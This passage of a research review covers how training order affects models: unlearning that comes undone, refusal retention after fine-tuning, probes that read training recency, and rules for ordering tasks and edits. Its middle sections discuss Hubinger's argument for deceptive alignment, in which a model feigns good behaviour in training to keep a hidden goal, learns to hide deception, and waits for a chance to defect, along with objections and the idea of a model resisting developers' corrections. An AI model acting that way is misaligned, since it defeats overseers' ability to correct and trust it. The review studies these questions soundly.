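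Deleting each face more thoroughly made the problem worse. Kim and colleagues gave SISS several times as many training steps per face, which cut the average similarity immediately after deletion from 0.28 to 0.07. After 300 deletions, 31% of the faces had returned, compared with 9.7% in the ordinary run. A likely reason is that longer training changes the weights more and so disturbs earlier deletions more. The comparison used one run of each version.

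After each deletion, Kim and colleagues searched for a slightly altered version of the face that the model could still denoise easily. Faces with such a version were more likely to return, so LASTING deletes the altered version that is easiest to denoise instead of the original image. It takes about 960 seconds per face, compared with 258 for SISS.

Jeong and colleagues protect earlier deletions differently, by recording how each one changed the model's output for a few noisy versions of the deleted image. During later deletions, they penalise any movement back along that change but allow movement in other directions. On the 48 Stable Diffusion images, this method succeeded 98.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% when they penalised every departure from the recorded output. The stricter penalty may have restricted later deletions too much, as protected directions can restrict later edits to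 a language model.

Later removals can also damage an earlier one without bringing back the erased concept. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion one at a time, using a formula that redirects each name to "person". With several existing methods, the prompt "Tom Cruise" eventually produced noise instead of a generic portrait. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noise that accumulates over many edits, as it does when editors change many facts in a language model. Erasure has an additional source of interference because every edit uses the same replacement and can shift the model's output for it. Keeping that output fixed raised the share of other celebrities who remained recognisable from 54.4% to 65.2%, compared with 70.6% in the original model.

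## Can two models pass the same tests and still differ because of their training order?

Networks trained in different orders can reach the same accuracy and still process their inputs differently, so developers' tests can miss an effect of order. In one experiment with language models, the order of two blocks of pretraining text changed how many refusals the model lost in later training. Some alignment researchers argue that such hidden differences could include a model's goals, but the experiments support only parts of that argument.

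### Same accuracy, different internals

Mutlu trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the reverse order. To reduce the recency effect, both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence. A pair counted as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs matched within 10,000 updates. The two networks in a matched pair still gave different answers to 3.1% of the images on average.

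Mutlu also compared the networks' activations, which are the numbers a layer's units produce for a given input. The measure was

H = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂)/2,

where CKA₁ and CKA₂ are the similarities in two of the layers. CKA, or centred kernel alignment, compares which images a layer treats as alike, so it ignores harmless differences such as two units having changed places. H is 0 when both layers match perfectly. It averaged 0.139 in the matched pairs. In five pairs that trained for 50,000 updates on all ten digits, H was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end, while the accuracies differed by only 0.18 points. The difference also persisted when both groups contained all ten digits, upright in one and turned by 90 degrees in the other.

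Mutlu doesn't report any pairs of models trained in the same order but with the images shuffled differently. The experiment therefore shows that early training leaves a lasting trace, but it doesn't show that swapping the groups leaves a larger trace than reshuffling the images would.

The networks' units may help preserve the trace. A standard unit, called a ReLU, outputs zero when its input is negative and then passes on no gradient, so later training can leave the unit unchanged. With units that keep a small slope for negative inputs, H after 50,000 updates was 0.115 instead of 0.155. H was lower in all five pairs, but five pairs are too few to be conclusive.

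The internal differences had little effect on new learning. Mutlu froze the networks and trained a new output layer on top of each one. With 500 labelled images per digit, the results for the two training orders differed by 0.09 points. With only 50 images per digit, the networks that had learned the low digits first did 0.58 points better.

### The last text before fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues found a much larger effect on later training in a language model with a billion weights. They made six copies of the model after it had trained on 49 billion tokens. Each copy then trained on another 500 million tokens from a different source: ordinary web text, web text with a different filter, writing about values and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and criticisms or revisions of those answers.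 All six then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal.

After fine-tuning, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy refused 88.2%. They also scored alike on instruction following and general ability. The similar ability scores are limited evidence that the copies are alike, because both scored about 25% on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, which is the score expected from guessing.

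Reinforcement learning then had a similar effect to preference optimisation, which had reduced refusal by about eight points more in the web copy than in the safety copy. Lu and colleagues used it to teach both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both reached about 59% accuracy. During this training, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy, although the reward depended only on the arithmetic.

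Most of the other sources gave little or no protection. The writing about values contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so memorised phrases such as "I cannot" probably don't explain the protection. In the one run that Lu and colleagues measured, preference optimisation moved both copies' weights by about the same amount, so the safety copy didn't simply change less. They do not know what caused the difference.

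To isolate the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many points of refusal each copy lost during preference optimisation, averaged over three seeds.

| Test of harmful requests | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
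| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Average | 20.9 | 35.9 |

The 15-point gap between the two orders remained after identical fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, so it reflects more than the usual tendency of the latest training to dominate. Still, the later text had more influence, much as the material learned last was usually the hardest to remove in unlearning. Lu and colleagues report the two copies' losses but not their starting refusal rates, so it is less certain that a developer would have judged the copies equivalent beforehand.

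The protection from safety text faded as the last 500 million tokens became a smaller share of the model's training. The table compares safety text with ordinary web text.

| Earlier pretraining | Last text as a share of it | Refusal saved by safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4,001 billion tokens | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

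The middle figure had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true effect there could be zero. A model with more pretraining also differs in other ways, so Lu and colleagues ran a second test that kept the starting point at 49 billion tokens and shortened the last text. A text of 50 million tokens, about 0.1% of the total, still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million had almost none. The last text's share of training therefore seems to matter. A 1% share of a four-trillion-token run would be about 40 billion tokens, a length they did not try. They also swapped the order of the texts only at the earliest starting point.

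*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that image networks pretrained for longer on one collection of photographs were less sensitive to small disturbances when they later trained on another.

The advantage of safety text also appeared in Pythia, another model with a billion weights, where the web copy lost 25.3 points and the safety copy lost 10.5, although the two were less well matched beforehand. The main safety copy kept more refusals but was not clearly safer. It also refused more harmless requests, and an automatic classifier found at most a weak difference between the harmfulness of its answers and those of the main web copy.

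### Reading the training order from activations

A model can also carry a record of when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for this in a Llama model with a billion weights. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string of letters, so the model could not draw on what it already knew. They divided the people into six similar groups and fine-tuned the model on one group after another. Then they asked a new kind of question, such as what a given string means, and recorded the model's activations.

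The average activations of the six groups, projected onto a suitable plane, lay almost on a straight line in the order of training. The lines pointed in roughly the same direction in four runs with different strings.

To find out whether activations also reveal when the model learned about a single person, they trained probes. A probe is a small classifier, here of the form

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h holds the activations for one question, w and b are numbers fitted to examples, and p is the estimated probability that the person belongs to the later of two groups. They fitted each probe on 80% of the people and tested it on the rest. The best probes distinguished the first group from the last more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones.

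The probe's accuracy fell to 50% in three basic checks: when the model had learned the six groups mixed together from the start, when it had received no fine-tuning, and when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels. The result also held in other models, including a Llama model with 8 billion weights, where probes reached about 85% accuracy.

Most of the probe's signal remained when Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether it came from the model being more confident about people who appeared recently in its training. In a two-stage version of the experiment, they chose the probe's training examples so that early and late people matched on six statistics of the activations, such as their overall size. In a separate test, they matched seven statistics of the model's output, including its confidence. At most positions in the question, the probe's accuracy fell no further than it did when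 they discarded the same number of examples at random. Measures of confidence over longer continuations explained a few more points of accuracy.

The probes give only an inexact measure of when the model trained on a group. When the model went through one group's material again in a seventh stage, that group moved to the recent end of the line. Training on a group for 15 rounds instead of five also moved it toward that end. But recency can't be the whole explanation. After 30 more rounds on all six groups mixed together, no group was more recent than another, yet the probes could still distinguish the first from the last about 63% of the time.

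The model can learn to use this information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it to report which of two stages had introduced a string, and it answered correctly for 79.8% of the strings left out of that extra training. They do not claim that it uses the information when answering ordinary questions. A probe can separate two groups using any difference between them, including one that has no effect on the model's answers. The researchers also did not compare the answers of models taught the same material in different orders, so their experiment does not measure how much order changes behaviour. A more direct test would shift the activations along the line and check whether the answers change, for example when an early and a late stage have taught conflicting facts.

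Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ask whether a model could use such a record to recognise beliefs that developers had recently inserted and resist them. They did not test this, but the main worry in the older debate about path dependence is that a model would work against its own correction.

### High and low path dependence

AI alignment researchers say path dependence is high if small changes to the training process can produce models that behave very differently on inputs unlike the training data. Early fixes could then shape everything that follows. Path dependence is low if similar training processes lead to essentially the same solution, in which case the order of fixes would matter little to the finished model.

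Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) presents evidence for both high path dependence, where different training runs produce very different models, and low path dependence, where they produce similar ones. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on exactly the same data, sometimes generalised very differently, and reinforcement learning with identical settings can succeed in one run and fail in the next. But some networks trained on arithmetic seem to make no progress for a long time and then converge on the exact algorithm, a phenomenon called grokking. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence and saw the two as ends of a continuum.

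### How the order of learning could produce deception

Deceptive alignment is a hypothetical failure in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves a different goal. The model would stop cooperating when it had a good opportunity to pursue that goal. Hubinger compares three kinds of model:

- an internally aligned model has the developers' goal as its own;
- a corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it;
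- a deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and does what the developers want so that training will not change it.

He assumes that all three fully understand what the developers want and behave perfectly in training, so no test of their training behaviour can distinguish them.

When path dependence is high, the outcome depends on what the model learns first. Early training gives it proxies, which are rough stand-ins for the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of a game level learned to go right instead. Further training can make the proxies more accurate and improve the model's understanding of the world, which eventually includes the fact that it is in training.

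If the proxies become perfect first, the model ends up internally aligned. When it later learns about its training, deception would not improve its performance, so gradient descent would not push it toward deception. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely when the goal is complicated. Improving the proxies and improving the model's understanding of the world both bring diminishing returns, so training should advance them together, and he expects most of the early gains to come from understanding the world.

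If the model learns how its training works while its proxies are still faulty, it has more information about what the developers want than its goals reflect. Gradient descent can correct the goals by replacing the proxies with a pointer to that information, which would make the model corrigibly aligned, but the pointer has to be exact. Hubinger compares such a model to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother, which goes wrong if that thing is a human.

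Gradient descent could instead turn a proxy into a long-term goal. A model that wants coins forever, and knows that training could change it, has a reason to do what the developers want for now. Hubinger argues that this change is simpler and gives the full performance gain at once. Training would then stop changing the goal, because a model with any other long-term goal would perform just as well in training.

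On this account, the same fix could have different effects at different times. Moving the coin away from the edge would correct the proxy of a model that did not yet understand its training. Hubinger expects that training an already deceptive model on examples of its deception would mostly teach it to hide the deception better. Both models could then pass the same tests.

### The argument when the path does not matter

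With low path dependence, only the properties of the finished model count. Hubinger considers simplicity, meaning how little the weights have to specify, and speed, meaning how little computation the model needs for an answer. His argument about simplicity splits a model's complexity C into three parts:

C(model) = C(knowledge of the world) + C(method of planning) + C(goal).

All three kinds of model need about the same knowledge and planning, so their difference in complexity comes from their goals. An internally aligned model must encode everything the developers want, and a corrigibly aligned one must encode an exact pointer to it. A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal. Simplicity therefore favours deception, and more strongly the more complicated the developers' goal is.

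Favouring speed makes deception less likely, because a deceptive model has to spend time working out that cooperating now serves its goal later. Hubinger expects this to matter less. He points to experiments in which the smallest networks that could fit their training data did worst on new data, and infers that developers will not favour speed strongly enough.

He concludes that training is likely to produce deceptive models whether path dependence is high or low. In a reply to readers, he put the probability at about 90% if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, and at about 70% if they keep scaling up language modelling alone. He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

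### Objections

In a comment on the talk, reinforcement learning researcher Robert Kirk questioned several steps in its argument. Extending a proxy into a long-term goal may not be a simple change, because the model must first be able to plan that far ahead. Some proxies, such as "start wrapping up", make sense only at a certain point in a task. The gap between a model's knowledge and its goals may also never become large, because the two could improve together if they use the same internal concepts.

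Kirk's objection to the simplicity argument seems the strongest. To imitate an aligned model, a deceptive model also has to represent what the developers want. An aligned model's goal could refer to that same representation, so it might take up no more space in the weights than a deceptive model's goal, such as "coins for ever". Hubinger's case for deception under low path dependence would then be much weaker.

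In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton accepts that order matters but argues that the dangerous orders are unlikely. To be deceptive, a model must pursue goals, care about the long term, understand the training objective and know that it is in training. Wheaton considers long-term goals and awareness of training very unlikely to arise in pretraining, but a pretrained model may already have a fair idea of what following instructions and behaving ethically mean. If it understands the objective before it has firm goals, further training can make that objective its goal.

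This reply depends on how good the early understanding has to be. A rough idea of ethical behaviour is itself a proxy, and if it became fixed as a long-term goal before training refined it, the original problem would return. A model can also understand what people want without having that as its goal.

Another problem is that the training data and its order are separate possible causes of a difference between models. According to one reply to the talk, in Hubinger's account each training step reduces the loss over all the training data. If that were literally true, reordering the data would change nothing, because every step would use all of it, though different data could still lead to a different model. Hubinger's argument is about the order in which a model acquires abilities and goals, which a developer may or may not change by reordering the fixes.

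A stronger source of path dependence may be a model's influence on its own training data. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, whereas the text in ordinary pretraining is the same whatever the model does. Suppose two copies of a model differ slightly in how often they try each of two methods that both earn rewards. Each copy gets more practice with the method it already uses more, so a small difference can grow. An early fix that changes which attempts the model makes would therefore change the data for every later fix. The rigidity that followed mathematics training in some chat experiments may have arisen in a similar way.

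When asked about such training, Hubinger said it hardly changes his conclusion. He argued that everything up to the first chance to do catastrophic harm can count as training, and that a deceptive model would behave well until then. His answer addresses whether deception could stay hidden, but not whether this kind of training makes the outcome more dependent on the path.

### Which steps the experiments test

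The order swap by Lu and colleagues supports the premise that a model's history can affect how it responds to later training, even when the data are the same. Their broader comparison shows that ordinary tests can miss such a difference. But their copies were matched much more loosely than the models Hubinger imagines, which behave identically on all their training data. The copies had similar averages on a few tests and may already have differed elsewhere.

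The same experiment provides little evidence that the effects of early training become locked in. Safety text gave little protection when 500 million tokens of web text followed it, and the last text had less effect when more pretraining came before it. Here, training order mattered mainly through the most recent text, whereas Hubinger's account of high path dependence requires an early proxy to survive all later training.

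*Fresh in Memory* and Mutlu's networks show traces that survive long training on mixed material, but neither study establishes that the traces control behaviour. *Fresh in Memory* also provides limited evidence on whether a model could understand its own training. The model's activations contained information about when it had learned something, but it needed extra training to report this. In 2022 Hubinger said that language models did not yet know they were in training, but he expected this to change. A later comment on his talk supports that expectation by citing research on models that recognise when they are being evaluated.

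The case for deception under high path dependence depends on the step from a faulty proxy to a long-term goal, which neither experiment tests. A closer test would give two copies of a model the same corrections and the same lessons about how its training works, but in opposite orders, and then compare their behaviour in situations that neither encountered in training.

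## Which ordering rules have been tried, and how have they fared?

Ten fixes can be made in 3,628,800 different orders, so a developer can't try them all. Researchers have therefore proposed rules for choosing an order. Some rules compare the tasks (the usual name for the separate pieces of a training sequence). Others use the model's current errors, the difficulty of the material, the curvature of the losses, or how much room each edit leaves for the others. Several rules beat a random order in small tests, but the advantage often shrank with larger models, longer training runs or longer sequences.

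Many of these tests compare an order with its opposite. A difference between the two shows that order has an effect, but a rule is useful to a developer only if it also beats a random order, which takes no effort to choose.

### Should similar tasks be neighbours?

Bell and Lawrence expected a network to forget least when each task resembled the one before it. They tested this on 20 sets of striped-image tasks, where they knew exactly how the tasks differed. For each set, they trained a network on the tasks in three orders, one that minimised the total difference between consecutive tasks, one that maximised it, and a random one. The order that maximised the difference gave the least forgetting. Its average forgetting was 0.056 lower than that of the order that minimised the difference, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither order differed significantly from the random one.

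Real tasks don't come with a known distance, so Bell and Lawrence also tried one based on curvature. They trained a separate network on each task j and computed, for every other task k,

c(j, k) = g_kᵀ H_j g_k,

where H_j is the Hessian of j's loss at the end of training and g_k is the gradient of k's loss at the same weights. The result is large when a step on k would move the weights in a direction where j's loss curves steeply upwards. One would expect such steps to do the most damage to j. But the longest route again gave the least forgetting, as the table of differences in average forgetting shows. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

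| Network and images | Longest minus shortest route | Longest minus random route |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, stripes | −0.065* | −0.021 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | −0.098* | −0.053* |
| ResNet-18, photographs in 10 classes | −0.105* | −0.043 |
| ResNet-18, photographs in 100 classes | −0.035* | −0.026 |

(For the third row, the paper's text gives −0.011, but the other figures in its table fit −0.105.)

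The longest route beat the shortest in all four tests but beat the random order significantly in only one. Each test used 10 to 18 sets of tasks, so a small advantage could have gone undetected. The gap between the longest and shortest routes was smaller for sequences of ten tasks (last row) than for sequences of five (the row above). Bell and Lawrence suggest that dissimilar neighbours keep the network's representations of the tasks apart, but did not test this explanation.

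### Why different neighbours can reduce forgetting

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, derived a similar rule for linear models. Each task has n random examples and its own ideal weights, and the model has p weights, more than n. Training on a task makes the smallest change that fits its examples. The fraction r = 1 − n/p is the share of directions that one task leaves free. If all the ideal weight vectors have the same length, the order of T tasks affects expected forgetting only through

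(1/(T − 1)) Σ c_ij ‖w_i − w_j‖², with c_ij = (1 − r)(r^(T−i) − r^(j−i) + r^(T−j)).

The sum runs over all pairs of positions i < j, and w_i is the vector of ideal weights for the task in position i.

Suppose there are four tasks, two of kind A and two of kind B, and r = 0.5. Tasks of the same kind have the same ideal weights, and the squared distance between the two kinds is 1. The formula then gives these contributions to forgetting:

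| Order | Contribution to forgetting |
|---|---|
| A, B, A, B | 0.354 |
| A, B, B, A | 0.375 |
| A, A, B, B | 0.438 |

Lin and colleagues prove that for four or six tasks split evenly between two kinds, alternating the kinds gives the least forgetting. In these cases, the coefficient on the difference between the first two tasks is negative, so making those tasks more different lowers forgetting.

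This happens partly because of how researchers define forgetting, which is a task's final error minus its error just after training on it. A task that follows a very different one has a higher error on new data from the start, so it has less to lose. The final error alone leads to another rule. In the same model, it depends on order only through

Σ_i r^(T−i) Σ_k ‖w_k − w_i‖².

The inner sum measures task i's total distance from the other tasks, and the task's position in the order determines how much that distance counts. Which tasks are neighbours makes no difference. In the example, every task has the same total distance from the others, so the final error is the same in all three orders, although forgetting differs.

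When tasks differ in how unusual they are, putting the most unusual one first helps keep the final error low. But when a single odd task is mixed with otherwise identical ones, forgetting is lowest if the odd task comes between second place and the middle of the sequence. A rule that only reduces forgetting may therefore not produce the best final model.

Lin and colleagues checked the forgetting results on handwritten digits, using small image networks and three seeds. When one of six tasks differed from the rest, forgetting was lowest if that task came in the first half. When there were two kinds of task, one of the orders that alternated between them gave the least forgetting.

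### Typical tasks last

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, found that the final error can depend on which tasks are next to each other in the order and on where the more typical tasks are placed. In their linear model, tasks can have correlated inputs, so training on one changes the outputs for another. Their formula for the final error becomes simple arithmetic when all the tasks require the same output.

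Suppose the required output is 1 for each task and the model starts at 0. A change made for one task also changes the output for another, in proportion to the correlation between them. Task B is typical, with a correlation of 0.5 with both A and C, while the correlation between A and C is only 0.25. In the order A, C, B, training on A adds 1. This raises C's output to 0.25, so training on C adds 0.75. These two changes raise B's output to 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875, so training on B adds only 0.125. The table gives the final outputs for this order and two others.

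| Order | Output for A | Output for B | Output for C | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 1.25 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.066 |
| A, B, C | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.203 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 1.44 | 1.09 | 0.200 |

The third order is the first in reverse, so adjacent tasks are equally dissimilar in both. Yet the error is three times larger when the typical task comes first. We can therefore choose between these two orders by typicality, but not by the dissimilarity of adjacent tasks.

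Li and Hiratani prove versions of both rules for tasks whose similarities are positive and nearly equal. Unusual tasks should come early and typical ones late, and consecutive tasks should be dissimilar. In a chain of five tasks, where each resembles the next, the worst order had about seven times the error of the best. The best orders can do poorly at first, and in one simulation a good order did worse than the average of random orders until about the fourth task.

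To apply the rules to image networks, Li and Hiratani estimated similarity from how well a network trained on one task did on another without further training:

ρ_AB = 1 − ½(√(e_AB/s_AB) + √(e_BA/s_BA)).

Here e_AB is the error on B of a network trained on A, and s_AB is its error when the labels of B are shuffled, which represents guessing. If these are 0.18 and 0.50 in one direction and 0.32 and 0.50 in the other, the square roots of the ratios e/s are 0.6 and 0.8, and the similarity is 0.3.

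Li and Hiratani tested sequences of two-class tasks drawn from pictures of clothing and two collections of photographs. On all three, putting typical tasks last gave higher final accuracy than the reverse order and the average random order. The longest route through the tasks also beat the shortest route and the random average, but putting typical tasks last did slightly better. The advantage of putting typical tasks last grew as the sequence went from three tasks to seven, whereas Bell and Lawrence found a smaller effect in their longer sequences. The networks were small, and Li and Hiratani leave tests on language models to future work.

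Both rules need data from every task in advance. Estimating the similarities also takes one training run per task before the main sequence begins. This takes far less compute than trying every order, but could still double the compute needed for a short sequence.

### Choosing the next task greedily

A greedy rule picks one task at a time, using the model as updated by training on the previous task to choose the next. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) studied two such rules in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* The largest-distance rule picks the task that would move the weights farthest. The largest-residual rule picks the task on which the model currently has the highest loss.

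Both rules come from methods for solving systems of equations one at a time. Suppose some setting of the weights satisfies every task, and training on a task projects the weights onto the nearest point that satisfies it. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

(new distance)² = (old distance)² − (length of step)²,

where both distances are to the setting that satisfies everything. The longest available step therefore brings the model closest to that setting.

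In the earlier example with two weights, the model starts at (0, 0). Fix A requires x = 1, fix B requires x + y = 0, and the point (1, −1) satisfies both. Both greedy rules start with A, because A would move the model by 1, while B already holds and would not move it. Starting with A gave a final squared error of 0.25, compared with 1 when B came first.

Tsipory and colleagues compared the rules with random orders on 50 synthetic regression tasks and on 50 two-class tasks made from photographs. For the photographs, they trained only a final linear layer on features from a fixed network, with a penalty for moving far from the previous weights. Both greedy rules did better than random orders and about as well as each other. The largest-residual rule is easier to use because it needs only the model's loss on each remaining task. Estimating that loss from 1% of the data did not worsen the results.

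The rules can also fail badly. For a random order, earlier work guarantees that the expected average loss after k tasks is at most 13/√k, so it must approach zero in long sequences. Tsipory and colleagues constructed sets of d − 1 tasks, with d weights, on which both greedy rules finish with a loss of at least

1/8 − 1/(4d)

for any d of 30 or more. With 1,000 weights, this is about 0.125 on a scale where the untrained model's loss is at most 1. Their tasks trick the greedy rules into a sequence that slowly raises the loss on all of them. The guarantee for random orders drops below 1/8 only after about 10,800 tasks, so this is mainly a warning about worst cases and very long sequences.

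Part of the problem is that each task can appear only once, so a greedy rule uses up the most dissimilar tasks early. If the rule can repeat tasks, the loss must shrink at least as fast as 1/∛k. In the classification tests, however, repetition did not always help. Another remedy is to start greedily and switch to a random order once the steps become short. This hybrid keeps the guarantee for random orders. In a test on synthetic tasks, it did better than a random order but worse than a fully greedy one.

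Some earlier studies recommended placing similar tasks next to each other instead. Tsipory and colleagues point out that two of these studies trained a separate model for each task. Nothing could be forgotten there, and a similar predecessor gave each new model a better start. Tsipory and colleagues' own argument assumes that one setting of the weights can satisfy all the tasks, which is false when two fixes require incompatible behaviour.

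### From easy to hard

A curriculum usually runs from easy material to hard, in the hope that learning basic patterns first will help the model learn rarer or more complicated ones. Curricula have improved language-model pretraining in some studies but had little or no effect at larger scale in others.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models of 14 million to 1 billion weights on 300 billion tokens each. Every run used the same 2,048-token samples of text, in one of four orders. One order was random, and the other three sorted the samples by the age at which people typically learn the words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs. At the largest size, they compared only the random and verb-based orders.

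Samples with low scores came first. The scores correlated with the models' loss on the samples, at 0.62 for age, 0.73 for word frequency and 0.76 for verbs, so the early samples tended to be easier for the models. Much of the early material was computer code and structured data, which are fairly predictable but contain many unusual words, so a teacher might not call them easy.

To compare how smoothly the models trained, Elgaar and Amiri estimated the gradient noise scale,

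B = tr(Σ)/‖G‖²,

where G is the average gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradients around it. A high value means that individual gradients are a poor guide to the average. In models with 14 to 70 million weights, the random order tended to give noisier gradients than the sorted ones. In models with up to 160 million, it also led to trouble late in training. A few directions came to dominate the output layer, and the loss began to rise again. The sorted orders largely avoided this. At 410 million weights the difference in the output layer had almost disappeared, and at 1 billion the measured differences were also small.

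Even in the smaller models, accuracy gains were uneven. Sorting by verbs raised accuracy on one grammar test about questions by an average of 9 percentage points across models of up to 410 million parameters, but it did not help the 410-million-parameter model on that test. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy by 14 points on a test of phrases such as "at least". Elgaar and Amiri do not claim that the curricula made the models better overall.

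In one small model, reversing the verb-based order so that high scores came first removed much of the accuracy advantage, which shows that the direction of the sorting mattered. But the model's output layer still ended in much better condition than under the random order, so part of the effect may come from sorting in either direction.

Sorting also changed when the model saw each source of text. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put code early, medical abstracts near the middle and much of the web text late. The results therefore can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of moving whole subjects around. A developer who sorted her fixes by difficulty would have the same problem if the hard ones mostly concerned one subject. For edits to facts, starting with the easy ones helped little in the tests described earlier, although starting with the hard ones could cause an early collapse.

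### Predicting the better order from curvature

Sweeney uses the Lie bracket to choose an order for a particular purpose. The developer names a target, E, which is a set of data on which the final model should have a low loss. For two sources of training data, A and B, the planner computes

σ = g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

The expression in brackets is the Lie bracket. Its dot product with the target's gradient, σ, predicts how the difference in weights between the two orders affects the target's loss. For one step on each source, the target's loss after A then B minus its loss after B then A is about η²σ. The planner recommends A first if σ is negative and B first if it is positive.

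In the two-weight example, the bracket at (0, 0) was (−1, −1). If the target is the sum of the two fixes' losses, (x − 1)²/2 + (x + y)²/2, its gradient there is (−1, 0), so σ = 1 and the planner recommends B first. With a learning rate of 0.1, the planner predicts a difference of 0.010, but the true difference is 0.007. Sweeney reduces this error by computing the target's gradient at θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B), close to where both orders end, which gives a prediction of 0.007 here.

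The greedy rules put A first for the same two fixes. The total loss shows that the right order depends on how long training lasts.

| Steps on each fix | A then B | B then A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.410 |
| 5 | 0.274 | 0.258 |
| 7 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| To convergence | 0.125 | 0.500 |

Fixing B first is better when each fix gets up to six steps, and fixing A first is better from seven steps onwards. The planner uses only the slopes and curvatures at the start, while the greedy argument assumes training to convergence.

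The planner's accuracy in language models also fell as training got longer. Sweeney trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on pairs of sources, each a category of instruction data, and measured its loss on a third. The planner picked the better order in 98.1% of 480 trials after one step on each source, and in 73.1% after 20 steps. For preference optimisation, the figures were 98.9% and 72.2%. Guessing would be right half the time. With three sources, the planner found the best of the six orders in 87.5% of 200 trials, compared with 16.7% expected from a random choice.

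A trick makes the method affordable for many sources. Because a Hessian is symmetric,

g_E · H_B g_A = g_A · H_B g_E.

A program can therefore compute the product H_i g_E once for each source i and reuse it in every comparison involving that source. It then ranks the sources by adding up their pairwise scores. In the table, a rank of 99 means the planner's order gave a lower target loss than 99% of 500 random orders.

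| Sources | Steps on each | Rank among random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 56 school and university subjects | 1 | 99.0 to 99.6 |
| 30 school and university subjects | 5 | 89 to 96 |
| 85 programming languages, with Python as the target | 1 | 99 |
| 10 programming languages, with Python as the target | 5 | 86 |
| 7 categories of instruction data, with summarisation as the target | 5 | 99.8 |

These ranks don't show how much lower the loss was. After a single step on each source, even the best and worst orders may produce nearly the same loss.

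For one pair of sources, the planner uses three gradients and two curvature products, which together take about as much computing as seven gradients. Trying both orders for k steps on each source takes 4k gradients. In Sweeney's measurements, the planner was about 13 times faster than trying both orders at 20 steps. It therefore saves the most computing in longer runs, but its choice of order is also least reliable in those runs.

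The language-model tests also trained only two matrices in the last layer, about 1 to 2% of the weights. When Sweeney trained the corresponding matrices in the last eight layers of a Llama model, the planner was right in 80.9% of trials. The standard optimiser AdamW lowers the planner's accuracy further, for the reasons given earlier in the discussion of optimisers with memory.

Sweeney suggests that a developer making fixes could choose as the target a behaviour she wants to protect, such as refusing harmful requests. The planner would then recommend the order expected to damage that behaviour least, but it would give no guarantee about the fixes themselves.

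### Keeping conflicting edits apart

Liang and colleagues order edits by how much room two domains leave when a developer protects both. In each edited layer, their Conflict Index is

C = 1 − (free directions shared by both domains)/(free directions of the domain with fewer),

and they average it over the layers. In the earlier example of two domains that each occupy 60 of a layer's 100 directions, the index is 0 if they occupy the same 60, 0.25 if they share 50, and 1 if they share only 20.

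Liang and colleagues' "best order" has the smallest sum of indices between neighbouring domains. This puts compatible domains next to each other, whereas the similarity rules do this with dissimilar tasks. The similarity rules apply to training in which nothing protects earlier tasks. Liang and colleagues' method, Mu-Edit, protects the two domains before the current one in its list, so compatible neighbours leave the current edit more freedom.

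A low index does not guarantee that a new edit will work, because the index counts free directions whether or not the edit can use them. Two domains that occupy identical directions have an index of 0, but if a new edit's key lay entirely within those directions, a strictly protected update could not change the output for that key.

Liang and colleagues tested the order on Llama 3 with 500 edits from each of five domains. They applied the best order to existing methods as well as their own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after the whole sequence.

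| Method and order | English facts (ZsRE) | Chinese knowledge | Reading questions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, default order | 30.1 | 28.7 | 69.8 | 86.2 |
| AlphaEdit, best order | 55.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 88.0 |
| Mu-Edit, default order | 82.0 | 79.3 | 72.5 | 86.9 |
| Mu-Edit, best order | 88.5 | 85.1 | 74.8 | 88.4 |

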